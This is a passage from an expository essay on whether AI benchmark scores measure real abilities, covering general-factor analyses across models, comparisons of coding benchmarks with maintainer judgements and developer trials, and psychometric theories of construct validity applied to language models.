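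Kearns also tested how well each method predicts scores on a task it hasn't used. The structured model estimated abilities from 18 tasks, used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on the remaining task depend on those abilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal-component method and 3.56 for size alone. The lead over principal components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. But the structured model beat size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that the scores contain information about abilities that the number of parameters doesn't capture.

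The correlations between tasks also indicate that size explains some of what the tasks share, but probably not most of it. They averaged 0.64 before Kearns removed the effect of size and 0.48 afterwards. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect differences in training data and computing power, which can vary between models of equal size.

The general ability could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size, because size may be one of its causes. Older children have larger vocabularies and do better at arithmetic, but vocabulary and arithmetic are still real abilities distinct from age. However, the correlation between *g* and size shouldn't be treated as a discovery about how models think.

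Release date creates a similar problem, because recent models are better than early ones at almost everything. Krakauer found that the correlations persisted among models released at about the same time, which suggests that general progress isn't the whole explanation. On four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.73 among seven models from the following six months.

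Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share of the variation fell from 92% among those eight models to 64% among four later ones, after models trained for reasoning appeared. The drop is very weak evidence that the general factor is breaking up, because with four models and four benchmarks, the largest component would typically account for about 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

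### Models with common ancestors

Psychologists try to test people who are independent of each other, but many models on a public leaderboard are closely related. A contributor downloads an open model, trains it a little more or merges it with another, and submits the result as a new entry.

Suppose a leaderboard has 50 near-copies of a model that is good at both mathematics and French, and 50 near-copies of one that is bad at both. Across the 100 entries, scores in the two subjects are almost perfectly correlated. But there are effectively only two independent observations, and a straight line fits any two points. The two original models might have differed in this way by chance.

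The rule for grouped test items gives a sense of how much information such data contain. If 4,000 models come from 100 families of 40, and the abilities of models in a family have a correlation of 0.8, the average ability is only as precise as it would be with

4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.8) ≈ 124

unrelated models. An analysis that counts all 4,000 as independent will report far too much certainty. Large families will also have the most influence on what the factors look like. Hardy and colleagues allow for some of this by treating entries from the same contributor as related, but two contributors may have started from the same model.

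But shared ancestry probably didn't create the general factor. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a set of 3,862, leaving 591, and the average correlation between tests was still 0.73. Correlations are also strong in Epoch's and Krakauer's data, which include the major companies' own models. Those models are less closely related than the many copies on a leaderboard.

### Training data and the choice of tests

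Most language models learn from similar internet text. This could explain why they make similar mistakes, but a cause that affects all models equally can't explain why some do better than others on every test. Training data could explain those differences only if the models differed in how much useful text they saw, or in how many benchmarks leaked into their training data.

Leaked answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the leading models did about as well on the fresh GSM1k problems as on the public ones. Differences in the amount and quality of data are harder to rule out, because none of these factor studies varied the training data. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know which benchmarks are unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen.

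The general factor also depends on which tests the analyst includes. Twenty similar reasoning tests would produce a strong one almost automatically. Epoch's correlation of 0.68 between different categories is nearly as high as the correlation within categories, which is evidence against the general factor being a result of including similar tests. BenchMIRT provides some evidence that the choice of tests matters, since a second dimension appeared once the collection included many safety tests. The general factor in capability benchmarks may therefore be broad without covering everything people want from a model.

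A common factor can appear even when no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can be correlated because they draw on overlapping sets of skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark score is the sum of 50 of them picked at random. Two benchmarks share 25 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. An analyst with many such benchmarks would find a general factor accounting for about half the variation, roughly what Epoch found.

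Developers' priorities could have the same effect. Epoch contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately but customers want them all. In the contingent world, the companies with the most money and skill would still lead on most benchmarks, so the scores would look much the same as in the deep world. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics.

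In the deep world, a model with a high index should also do well on work its developer never considered, whereas in the contingent world it may do badly until somebody trains it for that work.

### Differences between models and changes within one

All these studies compare models with each other, so their factors describe how models differ. The factors don't necessarily explain how any one model works or predict what will happen when its developer changes it.

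Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics, and each gets the same score on factual recall as it does on mathematics. One factor describes the differences between the models perfectly. The middle model's developer then trains it further on mathematics, and its mathematics score rises from 70 to 78 while its recall score falls from 70 to 66. The two scores moved in opposite directions within this model, even though they rose together across the original three. Both patterns can be real, because they have different causes. The original models may have differed in size, which affects both subjects, while the extra training mainly affected mathematics.

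Krakauer similarly distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. The summary can be accurate and useful for prediction even if no single mechanism inside the models corresponds to it. Likewise, a stock index summarizes how hundreds of companies are doing without causing their profits to rise.

To look for a common cause within a model, researchers have to change the model and measure many abilities before and after. They could train it further on one subject, compress it, or give it more time to reason. If a single ability were responsible for most of the model's performance, scores on very different tests should rise and fall together, by amounts predictable from the tests' loadings. One result from *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that a single ability can't fully explain performance, since extra reasoning helped models much less with visual perception than with text.

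## Comparing scores with performance outside the test

A university can check its entrance exam by seeing whether students with higher scores later get better grades. Psychologists call this *criterion evidence*, meaning evidence that a score predicts something outside the test. An analyst could check whether scores on an AI benchmark predict scores on other benchmarks that the analyst held back, experts' judgements of real work, or what happens when people use the model.

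Other benchmarks are the easiest comparison to use but the least independent. Most have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model can do well on all of them and still struggle with a customer's vague request. Expert judgements and outcomes in use are closer to what customers care about, but they take longer to collect and are much harder to measure.

### Predicting scores on a newer benchmark

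FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Version 2.0 came out in October 2026, with larger tasks from more software projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of eight models on both the new version and the previous one:

| Model | Version 1.1 (rank) | Version 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
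| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94, but much of this comes from the two leaders, which are far ahead on both versions. Without them the correlation is 0.73. Among the four models that scored between 47% and 50% on version 1.1, it is −0.42. Four models are too few to show that the relation reverses, but their scores on the old version did not predict their order on the new one. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Cognition may have tuned it to the older version, or the model's 2.4-point lead may have been luck.

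Both versions also come from the same company and use much the same grading method, so some of the correlation may reflect the method rather than coding ability.

### Why the best two are hard to tell apart

Suppose that across a wide range of models, benchmark scores have a correlation of *r* with usefulness at work, and both follow a bell curve. If two models' scores are *d* standard deviations apart, the probability that the higher-scoring one is also more useful is

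Φ( *rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²)) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Take *r* = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 15 points. The higher-scoring model is then more useful 99.8% of the time if it leads by 30 points and 93% of the time if it leads by 15. If it leads by 1.5 points, it is more useful only 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

A correlation between test scores and outside performance across all models mostly reflects easy comparisons between strong models and weak ones. Customers usually choose between models near the top, whose scores are close together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1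 at 166, so Epoch's estimates also move by about as much as Astra's two-point overall lead. A programmer choosing between these two models would learn almost nothing from the overall index.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a software fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) also has to agree to merge the fix into the project. METR (2026) studied how often maintainers would merge fixes that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

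The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

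The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's standard error doesn't include that uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval for the human rate runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap is almost certainly real, but its size is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so models could rank differently by merge rate than by test results. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

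METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. This is weak evidence that the benchmark exaggerates how fast models improve, as opposed to the level they have reached.

Automated tests can also reject valid fixes, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

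### Writing the maintainer's judgement into the test

FrontierCode is an attempt to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Automated tests and a language model apply the criteria. The score is therefore a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, and it still needs checking against real decisions.

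In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the code could go wrong if somebody later changed where the function sends its output. The task's author made this a blocking criterion, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it up later. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of fixes that their own projects had already accepted, so such disagreements are probably common.

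Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on requirements that the instructions don't mention. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one place when the same fault also exists elsewhere, and the model should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 whose instructions spell out nearly everything, including the size of the graphs in the speed test.

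Cognition could validate the benchmark by giving passing and failing solutions to maintainers who had not written the criteria, without saying which were which. Outsiders can't easily do this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, has the label "Not enough info".

Epoch has also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a rubric based on the standards for human staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the employee standard. A ranking can't show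 this, because even the top model may fall short of what a job requires. But 11 tasks from one research organization are too few to compare the leading models or to draw many conclusions about other workplaces.

### Trials with programmers

A model can write acceptable code without saving anyone time, for instance if explaining the task takes longer than doing it. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

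METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. For example, suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time on 40% of them but makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, the remaining ones make up only a quarter of the tasks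 in the trial, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

Neither trial tests a benchmark directly, since both compare AI with no AI. To find out whether a higher score means more help, researchers have to compare people who use different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

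Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had a reason to avoid the trial or hold back tasks. But the result covers only one task and one pair of models. If METR repeated the pilot with ten models, it could plot the speed-up against each model's benchmark scores and see which benchmark best predicts the speed-up.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

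| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the later stages. In a simplified version of their model, where code *C* and human work *H* count equally at one stage, the output is

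((*C*<sup>−3</sup> + *H*<sup>−3</sup>) / 2)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Coding benchmarks measure how well models write code, so the gap between commits and releases is not evidence that they are wrong. People who adopted the tools did produce much more code, and the effects followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models made a difference. But doubling a model's score does not imply that it will produce twice as much finished software. The number of releases is also an insensitive measure for comparing models, because a large improvement in coding would hardly change it while people remain the bottleneck.

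Part of the gap may still come from something that benchmarks miss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies and found that coding agents led to longer reviews, with more comments and more requests for revisions. Reviewers may slow down because the code is hard to follow, which a benchmark that only runs tests would miss but one like FrontierCode might capture. If they just have more code to read, no coding benchmark could have predicted the slowdown. The rise in requests for revisions suggests that code quality is at least part of the problem.

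Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have discovered them yet.

### Similar scores but different research results

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, for example to grade thousands of essays, and may assume that any model with a good benchmark score is suitable. To test this assumption, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, first counted how often two models gave different answers to the same question. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the items in MMLU-Pro.

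Two models that each get 70% right could agree on every item if they made identical mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of items. Real models are somewhere in between. Yang and Wang argue that the disagreements are systematic because the models ran at temperature zero, without randomness in their choice of words. This doesn't quite follow, since a model that is almost undecided between two answers will still give the same one every time at that setting. Testing each model against itself with a slightly reworded prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from such near-ties.

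Disagreement matters for research when a model's mistakes are related to what the researcher is studying. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0, and the least accurate labeller gave the closest estimate. It had 85.0% accuracy, made random mistakes and gave an estimate of 0.62. A labeller with 93.6% accuracy that mostly missed side effects in treated patients gave 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that mostly missed them in untreated patients gave 1.43.

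Two published studies were then repeated with eight models as labellers. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human grades of the pupils' essays had shown an effect of 0.44. The models' grades gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all statistically significant. The second study had found that Russian state television tended to link officials with good economic news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

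These results show that the choice of model can change a study's conclusion. They are weaker evidence that models with equal benchmark scores are not interchangeable, because the eight models ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters and Yang and Wang don't show that the models had similar scores. One of the smallest models gave the smallest effect estimate for the essays. However, the model that agreed best with the human graders didn't give the estimate closest to theirs, so even accuracy on the task itself didn't reliably predict how close a model's estimate would be.

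A researcher can correct for such errors by having people label a random part of the data:

corrected effect = effect from model labels on all the data + (effect from human labels on the sample − effect from model labels on the sample).

The correction works whichever model the researcher uses, though a worse labeller requires a larger human sample for the same precision.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

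An average score gives the same prediction for every task. A more detailed method rates each task on several demands, such as technical knowledge or the need to guess unstated wishes, and estimates how much of each a model can handle. These estimates can then help predict the model's success on a task that no model has attempted.

Suppose a task demands both technical work and inferring unstated wishes, and a model has to meet both demands to succeed. Its chance of meeting each one is 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ability − demand))). Model X has an ability of 4 for technical work and 2 for inferring wishes, while Model Y has 3 for each. A fully specified task has a technical demand of 3 and an inference demand of 1, and an informal request has a technical demand of 2 and an inference demand of 3.

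| | Fully specified task | Informal request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78% | 12% | 45% |
| Model Y | 49% | 44% | 47% |

The models would score almost the same on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of task. But X would be the better choice for a company whose staff write detailed instructions, and Y for one whose staff send one-line messages.

In a fair test of such a method, raters judge the new tasks before seeing any results, and the predictions have to beat those made from the average score alone. Holding back whole benchmarks is best, because tasks from the same benchmark resemble each other. The method will fail if a new task requires something that nobody thought to rate, such as remembering what a customer said last week.

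### Are outcomes a fair standard?

Some people object that real outcomes are too poorly measured to judge a benchmark by. Random errors in the outcome do weaken its correlation with the score:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.9 for the score and 0.5 for the outcome, the observed correlation is only 0.54. A good benchmark can therefore correlate only modestly with a noisy outcome. The formula doesn't correct for biased outcomes, such as those in METR's second trial. Asking people how much AI helps them is cheap, but METR (2026) warns that survey respondents find complex numerical questions hard to answer accurately. In its survey, METR asks separately about speed and the value of the work, since people may spend the time they save on things that matter little.

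Outcomes also depend on who uses the model and where. *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI raised their quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Nearly all of the gain went to experienced programmers, with no significant gain for those early in their careers. A company's results might therefore reflect its staff more than its model. This is a serious problem when comparing companies that use different models, but a much smaller one in a trial that randomly assigns models to people doing the same work.

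The hardest objection to answer is that data on outcomes arrive late. METR published its study of maintainers in March 2026, and by November the newest model in it was several generations old. Such a study is still useful if the relation between scores and outcomes stays stable, because testers can then adjust the next model's score in the same way. Establishing that stability requires results from a few generations of models, which shorter trials would provide sooner. Each participant in METR's pilot did only eight hours of active work, so a tester could realistically repeat the pilot whenever a major model comes out.

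## When a score supports a claim about an ability

A benchmark score can help a company predict how much work its programmers will finish, even if nobody knows which ability the score reflects. But people who quote a score often want to make a claim about the model itself, such as "This model reasons well, because it scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark." Reasoning is a construct, so nobody can check the claim directly. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about what would justify such claims, and AI researchers now draw on three of their answers.

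### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for testers who have no fully satisfactory outcome to compare a test with. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They call the whole system of laws a *nomological network*. Some laws may connect one construct to another, but at least some must involve things people can observe.

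"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Either anxiety or academic ambition could explain this. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost no correlation with social class or career goals. Anxiety is the better explanation, because a test of ambition should correlate at least somewhat with career goals.

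Correlations with measures of the same or a related construct are *convergent evidence*. Weak or absent correlations with measures of different constructs are *discriminant evidence*.

A test can become more trustworthy than the observations that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Physicists then found that the readings followed more regular laws than sensations of heat did, and eventually explained why. People now trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer than the reading. A good reasoning benchmark might likewise become more trustworthy than people's impressions of which models reason well.

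To defend the claim about the mathematics benchmark in this way, a tester would first have to write down what else should be true of models that reason well. For example, they should also find flaws in legal arguments and solve puzzles in unfamiliar formats, and their scores should depend much less on how many facts they can recall. The tester could also check the effects of training. Cronbach and Meehl cite the point that a test may still measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but measures it poorly if coaching improves only the scores. By the same logic, if extra training raises a model's mathematics score but doesn't improve any of its other reasoning, the score is poor evidence of reasoning.

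Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate a test's degree of validity instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity's share is at most 84%. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, creativity's share is tentatively at least 0.60² = 36%. This lower limit is tentative because the test and the problem may also share something irrelevant.

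### Convergence when nearly everything correlates

Convergent evidence is easy to find for language models because even benchmarks in different categories typically correlate at nearly 0.7 in Epoch AI's data. A correlation of that size between two reasoning tests is therefore very weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

One remedy is to remove the effect of a shared cause such as model size. If tests *A* and *B* both correlate with size *S*, the correlation that remains at a given size is

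*r*<sub>AB·S</sub> = (*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>AS</sub> *r*<sub>BS</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>AS</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BS</sub>²)).

Suppose scores on a reasoning test correlate at 0.80 with scores on a working memory test and at 0.64 with scores on an emotional understanding test, and all three correlate at 0.80 with model size. After controlling for size, the first correlation falls to 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44 and the second to zero, so only working memory is related to reasoning in a way that size doesn't explain. But this adjustment removes too much if size itself makes models reason better.

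Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that testers measure each construct by at least two methods. If a multiple-choice reasoning test correlates at 0.75 with a multiple-choice recall test but only at 0.55 with a written reasoning test, the format probably affects the scores more than the ability being tested does.

Convergent evidence, meaning agreement with older tests, is circular if nobody has validated those tests. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a new benchmark whose makers say it measures intelligence because its scores agree with those of other intelligence benchmarks. If the older benchmarks mostly reflect how much computing power went into training, the agreement suggests that the new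 one does too.

### An argument from the score to its use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick defines validity as a judgment about how well all the available evidence supports an interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. He names two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a mathematics benchmark may never require a model to reason from conflicting reports. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score depends on something other than the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when a science test requires advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when a musician has already practiced the piece in a sight-reading test. Contamination makes a benchmark too easy in much the same way.

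The claim determines what counts as irrelevant. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that US teaching standards described.

Messick also includes the consequences of using a test. Suppose an insurer lets the model with the 90% score decide claims, and the model wrongly rejects claims from customers whose letters are badly worded. If the benchmark contained only clearly worded problems, the harm is a sign that it left out an important part of reasoning. But if the harm would have happened even with a perfectly accurate score, Messick would treat it as a policy problem rather than a measurement problem.

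Michael Kane later refined this approach by asking testers to write out the argument step by step, so that critics can attack its weakest step. For the insurer, the argument might run:

1. The harness marked the answers correctly.
2. The model would also get about 90% on similar problems.
3. Models that solve such problems also reason well about other things, including insurance claims.
4. The insurer can therefore let the model decide claims.

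Audits help check the first step, error statistics and fresh items help check the second, and comparisons with outside performance help check the third. With this approach, researchers can use every kind of evidence without first settling what reasoning is inside a machine.

*The End of Construct Validity* argues that defining validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation has absurd results. Early chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Under this definition, the claim that a test measured phlogiston was valid until other chemists refuted the theory. ShopMath presents the same difficulty. Before anybody wrote new problems, the claim that Model A reasoned better than Model B had some support, but it was already unfounded.

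A defender can reply that testers only ever have evidence to go on. That is correct, but a well-supported claim can still be false, so it is useful to have separate words for "well supported" and "true". Part of this dispute is therefore about which of these "valid" should mean.

### An attribute that causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the scores. A correlation isn't enough. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their arithmetic scores because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure arithmetic ability. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study how an attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

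To support the mathematics claim on this account, researchers would have to show that models differ in something that can properly be called "reasoning", and that these differences cause the differences in scores. They could start by ruling out other causes, such as recall. If they deleted an essential number from each problem, a model that still gave the original answers would almost certainly be recalling them. They could then try to strengthen or weaken a model's reasoning and check whether its score changed as expected.

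Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments and studies of how people arrive at their answers, so the two accounts overlap a good deal in practice. They differ most when a score has all the expected correlations but nobody knows what produces it. Cronbach and Meehl would count those correlations as substantial support for the claim, while Borsboom and colleagues would say the main work, explaining what produces the score, has not begun.

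### Can a human network describe a language model?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Freiesleben objects to Borsboom and colleagues' account because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving like people who reason. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid that problem but offer little help in saying what reasoning is, and Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl's approach is also more practical with language models than with people, because testers can run one model on hundreds of tasks, which few human volunteers would tolerate.

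Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a logical argument. They would then combine the results into a weighted reasoning score and check whether it correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the results don't match the predictions, researchers revise the benchmarks or the theory and test again. By this standard, a score of 90% on one mathematics benchmark is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that a model reasons well.

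A network borrowed from human psychology could easily mislead researchers. Freiesleben accepts that models may need a different one, but defends starting with the human network because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. That is a good reason, but Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmarks first when results and theory conflict is riskier. If some models reason well despite poor working memory, researchers who blamed the benchmarks would rewrite sound tests until the models looked like people. Scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence, which are predicted to be independent, might also correlate on sound tests because larger models tend to score higher on both. Researchers should therefore decide before testing which results would count against the benchmarks and which against the network.

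Human networks also vary in quality. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is probably a smaller problem for reasoning, where the theory of human ability is well supported, than for constructs such as morality.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might identify the causes that Borsboom and colleagues want. Freiesleben finds the results too fragmentary so far, because they mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or facts about Paris. Stronger evidence would be an internal structure whose disruption lowers scores on many kinds of reasoning but not on factual recall. Researchers would also have to compare models to show that differences in this structure explain why some score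 higher than others.

However, an attribute can be real without having a single location. A bridge's strength explains why it holds a truck, although no single beam contains that strength. Researchers can also change a model's training data or the wording of a question and observe the effect, which Sühr and colleagues consider a major advantage over research on people. Freiesleben is right that current evidence doesn't establish reasoning as a cause of scores, but the case for setting the causal account aside is weaker. Even on Freiesleben's account, a real cause would also produce a fitting pattern of correlations, so researchers could test the network first and look for causes afterwards.

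### Should AI models take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and check test questions using answers from a particular group of people, so the questions may not work the same way for a language model.

Personality is the clearest case. If a model's average scores on a standard personality test resemble people's, that is very weak evidence of a human-like personality, because answering without regard to the questions can produce similar averages. On this test's scale from 1 to 5, human averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. Each trait has 12 questions, and testers reverse the scoring for half of them, such as "I am quiet" on the extraversion scale. A model that strongly agrees with everything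 therefore gets 5 on half the questions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 3. Always choosing the neutral answer also gives 3, and random answers give about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

A better check is *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group that takes it. In a simple version, the answer to one question is

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + error,

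where *ξ* (xi) is the person's true level of the trait, *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on it, and *α* is the answer's starting level. If *α* and *λ* differ between people and models, the same score can mean different things. In people, agreeing with "I am outgoing" may mostly reflect extraversion. In a model, it may reflect a habit of agreeing.

The problem can also affect comparisons between two models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average over all questions. A developer who trained a model further on law could raise its score without making it more generally intelligent.

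Sühr and colleagues discuss one counterargument, Moritz Hardt's defense of benchmarks as a way to rank models, whether or not they measure a trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, accuracy changed but the models stayed in much the same order. Sühr and colleagues accept this, but add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. Commercial language models rarely meet that condition.

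Another reply is that many human tests are useful as collections of tasks. A good score on a chemistry exam shows that a model can answer chemistry exam questions, whether or not the exam measures the same trait in people and machines. The objection of Sühr and colleagues applies when somebody infers a model's intelligence or fitness to practice law from an exam score. They cite three lawyers whom a US judge punished for submitting cases that an AI had invented. The incident illustrates the danger of misplaced trust, but it isn't evidence that exam scores caused that trust.

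The paper's title is stronger than its argument, because Sühr and colleagues would also accept human tests recalibrated for AI. They agree with Freiesleben that anyone who uses a human word such as "intelligence" should show that the scores fit the human network. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to start with human constructs or to look for new ones that describe how models differ.

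### Matching the evidence to the claim

Wallach and colleagues adapted a framework from political science in 2025 to help evaluators see where a claim goes wrong. It has four levels, shown here with an invented example:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "reasoning" |
| Systematized concept | Reaching a correct conclusion from stated facts in at least three steps, without having seen the solution |
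| Measurement instrument | 400 new word problems, with a harness and a scoring rule |
| Measurements | The model's results on the 400 problems |

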